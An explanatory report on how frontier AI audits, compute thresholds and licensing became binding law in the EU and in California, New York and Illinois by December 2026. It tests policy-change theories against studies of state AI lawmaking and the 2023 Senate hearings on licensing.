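# How AI Audits, Compute Thresholds and Licensing Become Binding Law

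## The instruments, and what makes a government decision binding

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models with software that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. The largest training runs need so much specialised hardware that only a few companies attempt them. Since 2021, researchers, campaigners, officials and some of the companies have urged governments to require outside checks on these developers, apply special rules to models above a certain size, and ban the most powerful systems until a public authority approves them.

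By December 2026 parts of that programme bind companies. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute apply to model developers, and New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators and governors dropped or vetoed other parts, and some remain only as promises that a company can withdraw. A binding decision here means a statute, regulation or order that a government can enforce. Whether a proposal became binding depended partly on the instrument it used and partly on the institution that took it up.

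### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might ask a model for help in making a nerve agent and grade the answers, or give it a simulated company network to attack and record whether it breaks in. The developer, a government body or an outside group can run the test. Other rules determine whether a bad result has consequences. In the United States, the federal government tests models before release largely by agreement with developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists agreements between the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

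In an audit, an independent party checks whether a developer meets a stated requirement and writes a report. Illinois has the most demanding audit requirement among the US states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict viewing to its own premises and forbid copying. The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls.

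The developer writes its own safety framework and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes the Illinois audits as examining model risks and mitigations, but the statute doesn't require that much. An auditor could meet every duty in it without testing a model.

An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to have a model tested or a developer audited. California's SB 53 stops just short of one. It requires large developers to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in their risk assessments (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

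### The compute threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

FLOP, the unit of training compute, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would together need about 42 days to perform 3.6 x 10^25 operations. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time, but the training compute would be the same.

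Developers can estimate the total before training starts with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

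6 x (4 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP

The EU's line stands at 10^25 and the line in California, New York and Illinois at 10^26, so this model is well above the first figure and at about a third of the second. To reach the states' line without growing the model, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. (The formula overstates the total for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token; there one counts the active parameters.)

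The states also count operations used after the main training run. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same rule. If the developer in the example used a further 7 x 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 x 10^26 and the model would fall under all three state laws.

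A compute threshold determines which companies other rules apply to, but imposes no duties itself. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. They argue for compute because developers can estimate it in advance, regulators can verify it afterwards, and small firms and universities stay far below any plausible threshold. How well compute tracks danger is disputed. The US states combine compute and revenue thresholds. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer with some reporting duties, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. The EU has no such revenue threshold, and according to CSIS it can also designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk.

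A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and the analysts it cites expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Licensing

Licensing forbids an activity until a government authority permits it. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. A developer that needs a licence has to wait if officials are slow, whereas one under an audit mandate can train and release a model before the audit is finished, even if the government does nothing for a year.

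Some rules that look like licences are closer to registers. Starting on January 1, 2027, Illinois will bar every large frontier developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state until it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces a near-identical ban for New York. But the Illinois filing consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the statute sets no safety test for accepting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company of that size. A later legislature could turn such a register into a licence by attaching a safety condition to the filing.

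### From proposal to enforcement

A proposal begins to matter when it reaches the agenda, meaning that people with authority to act start treating the problem as theirs. Political scientists have written extensively about why some problems get there and others do not. Somebody then has to write a text, and many ideas disappear at this stage with little public notice. According to CSIS, California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, then removed that duty before the final version.

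Adoption is the formal decision, usually a vote followed by a signature. It can fail at the last step, as in 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that the legislature had passed.

Adopted rules often take effect only after a delay. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on July 6, 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts only on January 1, 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare and legislators time to reconsider. The EU, for example, has already postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

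A law can also take effect before regulators have the power to enforce it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate a provider, order changes or impose a fine until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) describes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal information requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

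### Who can make a rule, and who can undo it

Statutes are slow to pass because they must go through a legislature, and hard to undo because usually only another statute or a court can remove one. Legislatures can amend them quickly, though, when the parties agree in advance. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

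In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. The revised RAISE Act gives such powers to New York's Department of Financial Services. An agency can later rewrite its own regulation, normally after a period of public comment, so a change takes months or years. European usage differs. The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but this report treats it as a statute because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it as legislation in 2024.

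A president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can cancel it on the first day. Pistillo and colleagues trace the earliest compute threshold in force anywhere to President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order also doesn't have to bind companies. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

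An individual order applies to named parties and can take effect within days. An official issues it under an existing statute, without publishing a draft, and can withdraw it just as quickly. The export control directive of June 12, 2026 is an abrupt example. CSIS describes it as blocking non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

A company can drop a voluntary commitment. Twenty AI developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and no government can enforce them. All three US state laws make similar promises binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In Illinois, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies still choose the content of their frameworks, and may change it if they publish the new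 version and a justification within 30 days.

A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, and the same proposal can fare very differently in different venues. Legislatures write the statutes, which governors can veto in US states. Agencies fill in the details and supervise. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while US states mostly give the job to bodies that already had other work, such as emergency management offices in California and Illinois. State attorneys general bring enforcement lawsuits. Courts can strike down or narrow a rule, but only after somebody sues.

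Standards committees and private auditors also have authority, though it is less obvious. Company engineers usually do much of the committees' drafting, and nobody has to follow the resulting technical documents. But if the Commission cites one as a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with EU law. When lawmakers order an audit, they leave private auditors to decide, case by case, whether a developer has met a requirement.

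In the United States, the federal government can also override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can do this by statute, but a president acting alone generally cannot. An executive order of December 2025 instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The rules in December 2026

The table covers the EU and the US states but leaves out two California laws that regulate auditors and put no new audit duty on developers. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry has until January 1, 2029 to be fully running, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The table's start dates for the other state laws come from National Law Review's *California Transparency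 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| Place | Instrument | Compute threshold | Duty to hire an outside auditor | Start date | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk | None; the AI Office can evaluate models itself | August 2025 for duties; August 2, 2026 for fines | Mondaq; Soares; Help Net Security |
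| California | SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | January 1, 2026 | GovBuddy; National Law Review |
| New York | RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate; New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Yearly, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Skadden |

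## Theories of policy change and what they predict for AI rules

California, New York and Illinois chose the same compute threshold, but only Illinois requires yearly audits, and none of the three requires official approval of a model. Political scientists were explaining such differences decades before anyone proposed regulating AI. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why some problems reach a government's agenda while others don't and, separately, why governments never adopt some of the policies that do get there. Researchers often answer with one of three theories, all of which were developed in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s. An older and simpler rival claim is that the regulated companies decide which rules are adopted.

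### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 to explain long disputes that involve several levels of government and disagreement about both goals and technical facts. Sabatier and Christopher Weible revised it in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007).

The basic unit is the policy subsystem, the set of people who regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. It includes legislators, agency officials and lobbyists, but also researchers, specialist journalists and some judges. Sabatier and Weible call a subsystem mature when its members see themselves as a community of specialists and when agencies, interest groups and research institutes have long had units working on the topic. They study change over a decade or more.

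Frontier AI regulation doesn't meet that description yet. The first compute threshold in force dates from October 2023, and several of the offices now in charge previously did other work. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) write that the coalition literature leaves largely unclear how people organise in new subsystems, probably because they have not yet settled their beliefs about a new issue. The framework is therefore weakest on a young topic like this one, and some AI coalitions that look firm may prove temporary.

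Sabatier and Weible sort beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets over government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom give them up. Policy core beliefs apply those values to questions across a whole subsystem, such as how serious the problem is, whose welfare counts and how much authority government should have. They are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the budget rules of one programme, and evidence can change them.

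In the advocacy coalition framework, whether a company should need permission to train a model is a policy core question because it concerns the government's authority over markets. Whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is closer to a secondary question. If the framework is right, a good technical paper might change the threshold without persuading opponents of licensing.

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate at least loosely. A policy subsystem usually has two to five coalitions. Members remember defeats better than victories. They also tend to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, which is known as the "devil shift". This draws allies together and makes compromise harder.

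Coalitions compete using six kinds of resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, people willing to march or campaign, money and skilled leaders. Legal authority matters a lot, since a dominant coalition has more members in office than its rivals. Frontier developers have plenty of money, and they have unusual control over information because outsiders rarely get to inspect an unreleased model.

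Major policy change rarely comes from persuasion, but it can follow a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an economic crisis or an election that changes the government. Sabatier and Weible cite the 1979 Iranian revolution, which affected American car-pollution policy through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Change can also follow a shock from inside, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill, for which people in the oil subsystem were largely responsible. An inside shock does more damage to the coalition in charge because it casts doubt on that coalition's own policies. For frontier AI, a change of president would be an outside shock, and a disaster involving a model that had passed its developer's tests would be an inside one. Neither kind of shock is enough by itself, because somebody still has to use the opportunity to change policy.

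The other two paths to policy change need no shock. Policy-oriented learning, in which experience or new information changes what people believe, can take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. Negotiated agreement becomes possible in a "hurting stalemate", when every side finds the present situation unacceptable. Sabatier and Weible borrow a list of conditions that help from research on dispute resolution: every important group takes part, each can veto the result, the chair is neutral, and the funding comes from more than one coalition. They add that agreement is less likely when an unhappy party can pursue its goals elsewhere. For example, an AI company that expects Congress or the White House to override state law has less reason to settle with a state legislature.

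The political scientist Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that shared beliefs don't explain cooperation. Lobbying takes time and money, and a sympathiser can leave the work to others. Sabatier and Weible reply that trust reduces the effort of cooperating and that the devil shift makes its benefits look larger than they are, but concede that nobody had tested this. They also report mixed evidence on whether people act on beliefs or on interests. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair, studying offshore oil leasing, found that self-interest mattered more for commercial groups than for ideological ones. Weible found that among people involved in California's marine reserves, shared policy core beliefs were a better predictor of who worked together than perceptions of power. If both results carry over to AI, companies will change sides more readily than campaign groups, and a settlement will usually start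 with a company.

### Problems, proposals and politics

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith set out to explain policy conflicts that last for decades. John Kingdon was more interested in why an idea that specialists have discussed for years suddenly becomes law in a few months. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews in Washington with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport. He presented his theory, called multiple streams, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984.

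Kingdon described three streams that run side by side, each largely at its own pace. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. Statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a focusing event (something sudden and visible, such as a plane crash) can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals in papers, hearings and draft bills, and most proposals go no further. The political stream consists of the public mood, election results, changes of personnel and pressure from organised groups.

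To survive among policy specialists, a proposal must be technically feasible, fit their values and have a tolerable cost. The public must also be likely to accept it, and elected politicians must be reasonably receptive. A compute threshold easily meets the feasibility requirement, since a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts. An audit mandate needs qualified auditors and a definite standard to audit against. Illinois legislators addressed the first need by delaying audits until 2028 and the second by having auditors check each company against its own framework. Licensing is harder because officials would need a way to decide that a model is safe enough to approve.

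A policy window opens when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Some windows are predictable, such as a budget cycle or the expiry of a law. Others follow a disaster or an election. Windows tend to close quickly, as officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or lose a vote and turn to something else. A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time, money and reputation in a proposal and attaches it to whatever problem is at hand when the window opens. A proposal therefore often exists before the problem it is eventually used to address. An advocate of compute reporting might present it one year as a defence against AI-designed pathogens and the next as a way to keep track of a race with China.

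This flexibility makes the theory easy to apply and hard to refute. For any new law, a researcher can usually find a recent event, an earlier proposal and a sympathetic politician, and call the combination a policy window. The theory is informative only if researchers also look at cases where all three were present and no law passed.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change from one year to the next while a few change enormously. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, explains both by a limit on attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own specialists, whereas Congress and the president can take up only one or a few at a time (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*).

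Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates the specialists. A policy monopoly rests on a policy image, a mixture of facts and emotional appeals that makes the arrangement look right to outsiders. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents spread images of danger and environmental damage. When a policy image shifts, people who had stayed out of the issue feel entitled to intervene, and they usually want change.

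Baumgartner and Jones's account of federal crime policy illustrates this process. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and specialists went back to handling the issue. Each measure had reinforced the others, but Baumgartner and Jones do not claim to know which rose first.

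Each institution has its own rules and regular participants, so an image of an issue that fails in one may succeed in another. In a 1991 article on civilian nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones traced the issue through each institution that could act on it and described how opponents of an industry-friendly subsystem could appeal elsewhere. Deliberately moving an issue to a friendlier institution is called venue shopping. The many separate institutions of American government block most attempts at change, but they also give a defeated group other places to try. Baumgartner and colleagues note that even after an issue reaches the agenda, reform often loses its force when decisions are made.

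Frontier AI has no obvious long stable period, because there were no old agencies or settled rules to overturn. The nearest equivalent is the period when companies tested their own models and made voluntary promises, but it lasted only a few years. The struggle over images is easier to recognise. One side associates advanced models with growth and competition against China, and the other associates them with catastrophe.

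### The rival claim that business decides

Baumgartner and Jones open *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* by asking whether the American system gives privileged economic interests a safe haven or ensures competition among ideas. In 1971, the economist George Stigler had made an argument close to the first view. Carvão, Adler and colleagues summarise it in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026): firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence a rule than consumers, whose interests are scattered.

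Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But any of the companies could sensibly spend $20 million to stop it, while hardly anybody would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator over $10.

Regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, doesn't require bribery. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry or depend on it for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the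 concern to research, citing an article that urged policymakers to rely on scientific evidence but did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations.

These arguments show that companies have the opportunity to influence policy, but not how often they succeed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee came closer to measuring that in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) by comparing more than 30 federal agency rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Their finding applies to rules that agencies write, but most frontier AI duties so far come from statutes. It will be more relevant in New York if the Department of Financial Services uses its power to write regulations under the RAISE Act.

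### Predictions that could fail

By December 2026 the outcomes of the main episodes are known, and each theory can be made to fit nearly any of them after the fact. A harder test is whether a theory predicts the order of events, meaning who changed position, when, and what changed in the text. For each theory, the table gives at least one prediction that the record could contradict. These predictions are stricter than the original theories of Kingdon, Baumgartner and Sabatier, which were not about AI.

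| Theory | Prediction for AI rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalitions | Unless a shock gives supporters control of the institution, a compute threshold passes only when a former opponent gains from it | A threshold passes with the same officials in charge and its organised opponents gaining nothing |
| Advocacy coalitions | Technical evidence changes thresholds and deadlines but not positions on licensing | Prominent opponents of licensing come to support it because of new test results alone |
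| Multiple streams | Specialists had circulated the measure before the window opened | Officials impose a measure that nobody had proposed |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Licensing moves only after a focusing event and a change of venue | The institution already in charge of AI adopts a licence requirement in a quiet period |
| Business power | The largest developers never bear a serious cost that they jointly opposed | A government enacts such a rule over their united opposition, and it raises their costs |

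The threshold prediction can be tested only if "gains" has a fixed meaning, because anyone who changes sides must have seen some advantage in doing so. A reasonable definition would limit gains to an exemption, one uniform rule in place of several, a burden on a competitor, or protection from a worse bill. It should exclude relief that a tiring dispute is over.

The role of focusing events is also hard to test, because AI produces alarming news almost every month and some striking incident will precede any decision. For an incident to support the prediction about licensing, officials should have mentioned it when they acted, and it should differ visibly from incidents that led to nothing. Punctuated equilibrium doesn't require a large event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, in which one more grain can set off a landslide after a long build-up. A licence requirement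 that arrived without a disaster would therefore refute the prediction in the table but not necessarily the theory.

Theories of coalitions and of business power often fit the same facts. If a company endorses a bill after legislators weaken it, a coalition theorist sees a negotiated settlement and a follower of Stigler sees capture. The best way to tell the theories apart is to check whether companies with similar businesses take the same side. If they split, and each stays close to beliefs its leaders had stated earlier, commercial interest alone doesn't explain the politics. The state laws also spare smaller developers their heaviest duties. This fits poorly with the version of Stigler's argument in which large firms write rules to burden small rivals, but it is compatible with large firms softening rules they could not stop.

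None of these theories explains much about technical committees or audit firms, for which other researchers have developed separate ideas. In *Who Is a Stream?*, for example, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) discuss "instrument constituencies," groups that form around a policy tool itself.

### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI lawmaking comes from American states between 2019 and 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) used a survey and four case studies to examine why early AI bills often had support from both parties. They emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California took part.

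Respondents from both parties wanted action on AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent chose a statement calling its social and ethical risks a major concern over one that played them down. Forty-five percent favoured requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties.

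The parties disagreed, however, about the size and power of government. Formal regulation was preferred to looser oversight by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of giving government more AI expertise and capacity. They also ranked private companies much higher as sources of advice than Democrats did. Both parties put academics second for advice on ethical and social questions.

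The findings of agreement are less certain than those of disagreement. The percentages imply that about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, and with groups that small, a true gap of 15 points would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. The 31-point gap is large enough to trust for the legislators who answered, but they are probably more interested in AI than colleagues who didn't reply to the email survey.

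If these opinions lasted, transparency rules and risk assessments would attract both Republicans and Democrats, while licensing would divide them because it needs an agency with the staff and authority to deny licenses. That fits Sabatier's distinction between core and secondary beliefs. But the survey had no question about frontier models, and it closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

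### Four state laws on AI

For their case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started with 19 AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Five imposed regulations rather than, say, creating a task force, and the researchers found adequate records for four of those. They read the hearings and floor debates and compared the votes.

Idaho's 2019 law covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and there was no settled method for proving its absence, so the sponsor, a Republican, turned the bill into a transparency measure. Legislators dropped the bias requirement but kept a duty to make the tools' documents public, with no exception for trade secrets, and passed the bill unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies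 that insure bail, did much of the drafting and lobbying. The software threatened those companies' business because defendants released without bail don't need their product.

Illinois passed a law in 2019 that made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. It had support from both parties. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment contained no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

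The researchers could compare two Colorado bills, from 2021 and 2022. The first, on discrimination in insurance pricing, drew opposition or demands for radical amendments from ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The second paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, which arguably made it stricter. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, both from the security technology business, and some Republicans voted for it.

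Jacobson and colleagues conclude that sponsors choose which existing policy area to attach AI to, and that this choice affects the votes. They call this subsystem shopping, which differs from venue shopping because the institution can stay the same. The Colorado sponsors went back to the same legislature, but their bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate did not become the familiar one about criminal justice. By this reasoning, a frontier AI bill presented as a national security measure should face different opponents from one about discrimination.

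The Idaho case also bears on the coalition prediction about thresholds, since an established industry gained from the rule and pushed for it. It is relevant to Kingdon's feasibility test as well, because legislators dropped a duty to prove something but kept a duty to disclose something. California legislators made a similar trade over outside evaluators six years later in SB 53. Two examples are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worth looking for elsewhere.

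Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their cases can show how parties came to agree or split, but not whether the same conditions were missing when bills failed. None of the four laws used a compute threshold, required a licence or sent an outside auditor to a model developer. The opposition was also weaker than anything a frontier bill would face. Clearview AI, whose representative testified against the facial recognition bill, was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience. Jacobson and colleagues expected developers to organise better and agreement between the parties to become rarer as a result.

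### Getting a legislator's attention

Experiments can test what legislators respond to, beyond what they say they care about in surveys. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, a preregistered experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation. According to The Living Library's account of the study, one story concerned competition between the United States and China, and another the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

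Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 would have after either kind of message. Legislators responded equally to ethical and economic framings. The effects were larger in states with more professional legislatures and in those with less experience of AI policy.

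The result fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who can promote the same proposal by framing it in different ways. It is also weak evidence against the idea that technical expertise is what gets legislators' attention in AI policy, since a story worked at least as well. But clicking on a link is a very early step, and a legislator who attends a webinar may later vote against the bill. Nobody in this experiment lobbied on the other side, whereas frontier AI bills attract paid lobbyists, personal calls from executives and threats to leave the state. The effect of one email under those conditions is unknown.

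Attention inside government also depends on attention outside it. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) used time-series models and found that changes in how the public talks about AI generally come before changes in how federal policymakers do. But the public had no special influence on policymakers' attention to AI ethics, and what influence there was appeared only when people discussed AI's economic side. This is mildly discouraging for campaigners for frontier rules, who count on public fear of catastrophe. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Daniel Schiff applied Kingdon's theory to 63 federal strategy documents issued between 2016 and 2020, when AI policy was still mostly a contest over the agenda.

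### Debates across institutions in Germany

Almost all of this research concerns American states or the federal government. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023), in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, studied Germany from November 2017 to November 2019, when the national government was preparing its first AI policies. They compared newspaper debates, parliamentary debates and a government consultation. Participants in each stressed somewhat different issues and policy instruments, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but the debates converged over time. Lemke and colleagues interpret this as the beginning of a policy subsystem with its own agenda.

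In *Defining artificial intelligence*, the same researchers, Lemke, Trein and Varone, analysed 6,421 statements by politicians, interest groups, scientists and officials to see what kind of issue they took AI to be. Most speakers treated it as a matter of technology and innovation. Consumer protection, labour and education came up less often. A proposal to license models starts at a disadvantage in such a debate because it sounds like an obstacle to innovation. Germany still came under a compute threshold, because the EU adopted one in the AI Act. The debates in Berlin can't explain that decision on their own, and the statements predate the public argument over frontier models.

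### Interviews about industry influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, 10 cited academic research, and nine cited the way companies manage information. Interviewees worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

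The answers support Stigler's account of how companies influence rules, and the prominence of agenda-setting suggests that this influence would be hard to see in voting records. The answers are weaker evidence of results, because Wei and colleagues counted how many experts named each channel, not how often the channel changed a rule. The seventeen experts all work on AI policy, so they will also share many of the same stories. Testing the business-power prediction would take drafts, lobbying records and the dates when companies changed position, which the interviews don't include.

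### Simulated politicians

Some researchers have begun to simulate policymaking with language models that play legislators and lobbyists. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a test for such simulations, built from 1,233 laws and other policy instruments. The agents receive roles based on public records, such as votes and lobbying disclosures, then predict whether a measure passes, whom it affects, and whether it helps or harms those affected. Human annotators coded 679 cases, and the benchmark reserves cases from 2024 onward for testing.

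Le and colleagues found that letting separate agents negotiate did not beat a single model trained on the historical record at predicting whom a policy would help or harm. They also cite a review of 35 studies that used language-model agents. In 15 of those studies, researchers judged the simulated behaviour only by whether it looked plausible and did not compare it with what people had done. Le and colleagues do make that comparison, but they warn that removing later events from an agent's instructions doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in pretraining, so a correct "prediction" about an old bill may partly be memory.

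A simulated senator's vote for a licensing bill is not evidence about real senators. A simulation might help list the groups that a compute threshold or an audit rule would affect, including some that the bill doesn't mention. The legislative record is the place to check whether those groups acted and whether anyone in authority listened.

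## United States, 2023 to January 2025: licensing stalls and a reporting threshold passes by executive order

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, held a hearing on rules for AI. As Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, pressed each witness for two or three specific rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and the main witness, proposed a new agency that would license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before release and audits by independent experts. When a senator asked where the licensing line should fall, Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a capability threshold, which would be more accurate but harder to set.

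Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a commission's permission. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal agency. Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

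There were also signs that Congress would not act soon. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself, and told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the Senate was created to slow things down, and that the committee had only just approved bills on child abuse and social media after almost two decades of waiting. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, but noted that Altman and other chief executives had already been to the White House that month.

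### What a licence would have involved

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or publication.

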